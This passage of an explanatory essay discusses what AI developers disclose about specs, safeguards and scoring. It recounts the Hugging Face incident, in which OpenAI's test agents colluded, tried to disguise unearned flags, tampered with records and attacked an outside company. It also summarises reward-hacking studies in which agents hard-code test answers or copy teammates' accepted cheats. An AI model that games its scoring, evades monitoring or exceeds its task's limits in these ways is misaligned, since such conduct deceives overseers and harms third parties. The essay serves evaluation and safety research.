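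Neither study measured what happens when a company publishes a spec. The researchers added many purpose-written documents to the training data, whereas one 84-page constitution is a tiny fraction of the text on the web. Copies and commentary add to that fraction, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have put their documents in the public domain, so other developers are free to train on them. If the results carry over, a published description of good behaviour is more likely to help later models than to harm them.

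Published accounts of misbehaviour are more of a concern. Auditors need to describe the failures they find, and OpenAI's spec includes examples of bad answers next to good ones. Developers can filter such text out of their training data or add more examples of good behaviour. Either seems better than discouraging people from reporting failures, since users and other researchers need to know about them.

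### What a developer can keep private

A developer can publish its standards and still keep parts of its safeguards secret, as an examiner publishes the syllabus but not the questions. The table shows this division for a chatbot.

| Part of the safeguard | Who should see it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The rules, their order of priority and who can override them | Everyone | Users need them to understand refusals, and auditors need them to find violations |
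| The subjects that unpublished guidelines cover | Everyone | People can then tell where the public text is incomplete |
| Current test cases | The developer and auditors | A model trained on them could pass without following the rules elsewhere, and testers can write new ones |
| Attack patterns that the developer is watching for | The developer and auditors, while the patterns are in use | Attackers would switch to other wordings |
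| The exact threshold of a misuse filter | The developer and auditors | Attackers could aim just below it, although they may find it by repeated attempts |
| Specs for models that only the company uses | At least an auditor | Outsiders can't observe how these models behave |

Secret test cases fit the key analogy best because replacing them doesn't change what the model should do. A filter's threshold fits less well because moving it to stop attackers may also block more honest users, like the person who wanted to study synthetic biology.

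Anthropic says it may give Claude specific guidelines on jailbreak patterns, but doesn't say whether it will publish them. Keeping them private for a while would be reasonable, since honest users don't need to know which phrases attackers currently favour. A private guideline to recommend Anthropic's own products would be different, because it would change the advice honest users receive. Anthropic promises that its published principles can explain every guideline, which should rule this out, but only someone who can read the private guidelines can check.

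## Telling AI agents how they are scored

A model spec covers behaviour in general. Someone who gives an AI agent a particular task, such as writing a program, also needs a way to score the result, and has to decide how much of the scoring method to show the agent. This information can help an agent do the task better, but an agent that aims only for a high score can use it to get one without doing the task.

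### What an evaluator can disclose to an agent

Suppose a shop asks a coding agent for a program that calculates postage. The table lists five things the shop could tell the agent, and what each kind of agent could do with them.

| | Postage example | An agent that wants to do the task | An agent that only wants the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | The program must give the right price for any parcel | Knows what to build | Gains little |
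| The prohibitions | Don't edit the tests or write the expected answers into the program | Avoids shortcuts the shop would reject | Obeys only if breaking the rule seems likely to cost it marks |
| The rubric | 80% of the marks for correct prices, 20% for clear code | Knows how much effort to put into clarity | Goes for whichever marks are easiest to get |
| The test items | 20 parcels with their correct prices | Can find its own mistakes | Can write a program that knows only those 20 prices |
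| How the shop detects violations | A second model searches the code for prices from the tests | Rarely needs to know | Can disguise the prices |

The shop should disclose the goal and the prohibitions, because an honest agent can't respect limits it doesn't know about. It can also disclose the rubric if good work is the easiest way to meet it. Test items help both honest agents and those that want to cheat, so the shop could show some and hold out the rest. Details of how the shop detects violations mostly help an agent that wants to cheat, although knowing that some check exists might deter that agent.

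The shop can't easily tell which kind of agent it has, because both behave the same way whenever the scorer rewards what the shop wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two kinds by training models on invented documents about a grader whose preferences conflicted with what users or developers wanted. For example, a model might learn that the grader dislikes comments in code, and then be asked for code with plenty of comments.

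The researchers, most of them at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that included no safety training. These versions often sided with the grader, and did so more as training went on. Models with safety training may behave differently, but an evaluator shouldn't assume that an agent cares about the task for its own sake.

### The Hugging Face incident

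In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It used the benchmark from *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), which was built from 898 real security flaws. In each task, the agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to obtain a secret string, called a flag. Under the published rules, an attempt succeeds only if the flag is correct and a second AI agent reads the record of the attempt and concludes that the first agent used the intended flaw.

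OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. It told them to use only the intended flaw and warned that any other approach would fail, but they didn't know exactly how it would score them. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the precise wording isn't public.

Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, because it is hard to tell in advance whether an attacker could exploit a particular flaw. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%.

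*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from the records of about 1,300 agents and the messages they exchanged. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. Within hours they could produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. They could have got full marks by submitting these flags, because OpenAI hadn't set up the second check. But they had read the public ExploitGym paper and believed a judge would read their records and disqualify them.

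Many of the agents therefore worked on making their flags look legitimate. They tried to learn how the scorer worked and to tamper with the records of their actions. Some gave up their chance of passing so they could gather information for the others. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they hoped to find clues about the scorer.

Wijk and colleagues had a language model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts. It classified learning about the scorer as the main motive for about 60, and finding solutions or records as the main motive for about 30. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications closely, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate.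 OpenAI's own account puts more weight on the search for solutions. Since most of the agents apparently wanted both, the accounts differ mainly in emphasis.

### Would disclosure have prevented the attack?

The incident shows that keeping a scorer secret can give agents a reason to investigate it. Despite the secrecy, the agents formed a view of how OpenAI would score them, based on the best public source. They were right that they needed the correct flag, but wrong that a judge would read their records. This false belief deterred them from submitting flags they hadn't earned, but it also drove them to find out how to fool the judge.

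It doesn't follow that OpenAI could have prevented the attack by explaining the scoring. The table gives plausible guesses about what would have happened if OpenAI had told the agents more.

| What OpenAI could have done | Likely effect on agents with impossible tasks |
|---|---|
| Said truthfully that nobody would check their method | They submit the flags they already have, and OpenAI counts unsolved tasks as solved |
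| Run the check, and said only that it existed | They believe roughly what they already believed when they joined the attack |
| Run the check, and explained exactly how it worked | They have less reason to investigate the scorer, but they know what they need to fake |
| Said that some tasks might be impossible, and given them a way to report this | Those that want to do the task can stop, and the rest stop only if reporting pays |

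Telling the truth about the missing check might have removed the main motive for the attack, but it would also have ruined the test by leading OpenAI to overestimate how well its models could exploit software flaws.

The attack had causes other than secrecy. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among the 22% that no model had ever solved. Agents that could reason for longer were more likely to join the discussion. OpenAI had also failed to isolate the agents, and didn't notice the attack until about a week after it peaked. Nobody ran the same test with an open scorer, so we can't tell how much difference secrecy made.

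The agents also had a clear rule. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and one reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Better instructions might still have helped. In preliminary tests, OpenAI gave agents the system prompt and surrounding software from its coding product, which encourage them to stay within bounds. The agents' tendency to attack outside systems fell to less than 1% of its previous level. Because OpenAI changed the prompt and the software together, we don't know how much of the drop came from the prompt alone.

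Giving agents a way to report impossible tasks seems the most promising option in the table. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did. Some thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it.

The reward for such reports is hard to set, however. Suppose solving a task earns 1 point, reporting it as impossible earns 0.1, and failing earns nothing. An agent that cares only about its score will report a task only if it thinks its chance of passing, by honest means or otherwise, is below 10%. If it thinks a cheat has a 30% chance of working, it will cheat. Raising the reward to 0.4 would stop that, but the agent would then also give up on tasks it had a 35% chance of solving honestly. The evaluator therefore also has to make cheating less likely to work.

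The agents knew they were taking a test, since they had identified the benchmark and read its paper. Models don't always behave better when they recognise a test. Schoen and colleagues found that awareness of being tested made covert actions less common in the OpenAI models they studied. But *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that often correctly identified tests of its alignment, reasoned at length and then chose the misaligned action anyway. Perhaps a model behaves well if it thinks a test means someone is watching for misconduct, and badly if it thinks a test means only the score matters. If so, telling an agent that it is being tested could make its behaviour better or worse.

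### Setting impossible tasks on purpose

Researchers had already been giving agents impossible tasks to see what makes them cheat. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests in existing programming problems so that they contradicted the written description. For example, if the correct answer under the description was 2, the altered test might require 3. The researchers told the agents to follow the description, so an agent could pass only by cheating.

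The exact instructions made a large difference to some of the models, which dated from 2025. On one set of short problems, GPT-5 cheated up to 92% of the time when the researchers told it only to implement the function and leave the tests alone, with or without a request to pass them all. When they told it to stop and explain the fault if a test contradicted the description, and not to write code just to pass, its cheating rate fell to 1%, and o3's fell from over 85% to 33%. The stricter instructions didn't significantly change how well the models did on the original, solvable problems.

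This supports disclosure. All the versions prohibited editing the tests, but only the stricter ones told the agent what to do when the tests and the goal conflicted. On harder problems involving several files, however, strict instructions reduced GPT-5's cheating only from 66% to 54%.

Letting agents flag a faulty task for a human worked better on those harder problems. When Zhong and colleagues added this option, GPT-5's cheating fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Flagging a task ended the attempt without a pass, so these models reported faulty tasks without being rewarded for it. This suggests that many of them weren't purely seeking the score.

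Unclear goals may also encourage cheating. *EvilGenie* (2025), another benchmark for coding agents, found far more cheating on ambiguous problems than on clear ones. But only 9 of its 154 problems were ambiguous, so this is weak evidence.

### Visible and hidden tests

An evaluator could hide the tests to stop agents from copying the expected answers. When Zhong and colleagues did so, cheating fell almost to zero. The drop was partly inevitable, since an agent can hardly produce a wrong answer it has never seen. But the agents also did worse on the original problems, probably because tests include details that a written description leaves out.

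Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored their honest performance. It also stopped them from editing the tests, which was the main way models such as Claude Opus 4.1 cheated. The agents could still write programs that recognised particular test inputs.

Feedback has a similar trade-off. Letting agents see which tests they had failed and try again raised their pass rate on solvable problems from 80% to 83%, averaged across models. It also raised their cheating rate on impossible ones from 33% to 38%.

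The evaluator can instead show some tests and hide others. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) did this with 30 large programming tasks, from a program that reads a data format to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests checked each feature separately, and the hidden ones checked whether the features worked together, as the written description required. For a database, one visible test might check whether the program can join two tables, and another whether it can group the rows of one table. A hidden test would check whether it can do both in a single query.

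Nearly every agent got close to full marks on the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely. One database passed all the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones. The gap tended to be larger for longer programs and weaker models.

In the most extreme case, an agent had to write a compiler, which translates programs into instructions a computer can run. It instead wrote a 2,900-line table of the correct outputs for the visible tests. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software managing the run kept whichever version did best on the visible tests, so it chose the table.

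Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agents wrote each feature separately and never built the common structure the features needed to work together. Zhao and colleagues count any gap between visible and hidden test scores as reward hacking, but an agent trying honestly can make the same mistake. *Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones isn't enough to prove reward hacking, so it also used a monitor to look for signs such as answers copied from the tests.

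Showing agents more of the tests seems to help when they lack information, but not when they lack ability. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap for the database fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agent could do the work but hadn't known it mattered. For the compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, apparently because the agent struggled to meet conflicting demands. On several other tasks, the gap hardly changed.

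### What accepted work tells other agents

Agents working in teams can also learn the criteria by seeing which work the evaluator accepts. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Most used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents got ImpossibleBench problems with one faulty test, and instructions not to write code for particular test inputs and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

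In the team experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic check marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one. The check therefore rewarded cheating, even though the written rule prohibited it.

The table gives results from several of the experiments. Their designs differed, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
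|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| A record containing only honest work | 4% |
| No teammates' work, but a sentence explaining that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests | 44% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

Agents that rarely cheated when working alone almost always cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Accepted work shows which criteria the evaluator really applies, and these agents followed those criteria instead of the written rule. Telling agents in one sentence how work was accepted had a similar but weaker effect. The sentence was true, but it described only the scoring and implied that the prohibition didn't count.

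Many agents copied cheats that they could see had been rejected, so permission doesn't fully explain the copying. A teammate's cheat also showed them how to pass the faulty test, which no correct program could do. If an evaluator marks a cheat as rejected but leaves it in the shared record, other agents can still learn the method from it.

Agents cheated less when the researcher added a note that the visible test was known to be faulty, but the effect varied by model. The share that cheated dropped from 86% to 44% among GPT-4.1 agents and from 61% to 32% among GPT-5.6 Terra agents, but only from 95% to 81% among Luna agents. After an honest teammate posted a warning about the test, 20% of agents cheated if the record showed the cheat without a label, compared with 82% if it showed the cheat as accepted.

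Unlike some other models, Claude Opus 5.5 didn't copy the cheating and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation (70% against 32%), but the difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on one problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the next.

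Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, so that cheats don't stand in the record as examples. The experiments didn't include this step, and they covered only programming problems with a faulty test. But the advice makes sense more generally, because an evaluator can't expect agents to follow a written rule while accepting work that breaks it.

### When the score is also the reward

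Developers also use scores as rewards when they train a model. They can calculate the score from tests or have another model apply a rubric. Hiding the rubric from the model being trained gives little protection, because that model learns from its rewards which outputs score well.

Aich and colleagues criticised a decision-memo rubric that gives clear headings five times as many points as the right recommendation. Using it as a reward would train a model to favour headings over good advice even if the model never saw the rubric, so the developer would need to fix the rubric rather than hide it.

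OpenAI found examples of misplaced rewards when it reviewed the training that preceded the Hugging Face incident. In one case, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received the reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Similar cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident.

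If a developer can't find every such loophole, it could tell the model during training that exploiting the score is allowed, which is called *inoculation prompting*. The idea is that a model learns to disobey instructions if it is rewarded for an exploit they prohibit. If the instructions allow the exploit, the model can get the reward without disobeying, and the developer hopes that it will still obey when a later user prohibits exploits.

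*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* predicts that inoculation prompting could slow, but not stop, the growth of a model's tendency to seek the grader's approval. The prompting might even speed up this growth if the model hadn't noticed any conflict between the reward and what the developer wanted. Prohibiting exploits while rewarding them would probably make the tendency grow much faster. Researchers still need to test these hypotheses.

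Permission of this kind belongs only in training. In Vaid's experiments, 44% of agents cheated after being given a similar sentence, which described how their code would be accepted. A developer that uses such permission has to give agents working for real users the opposite instruction and test whether they follow it.
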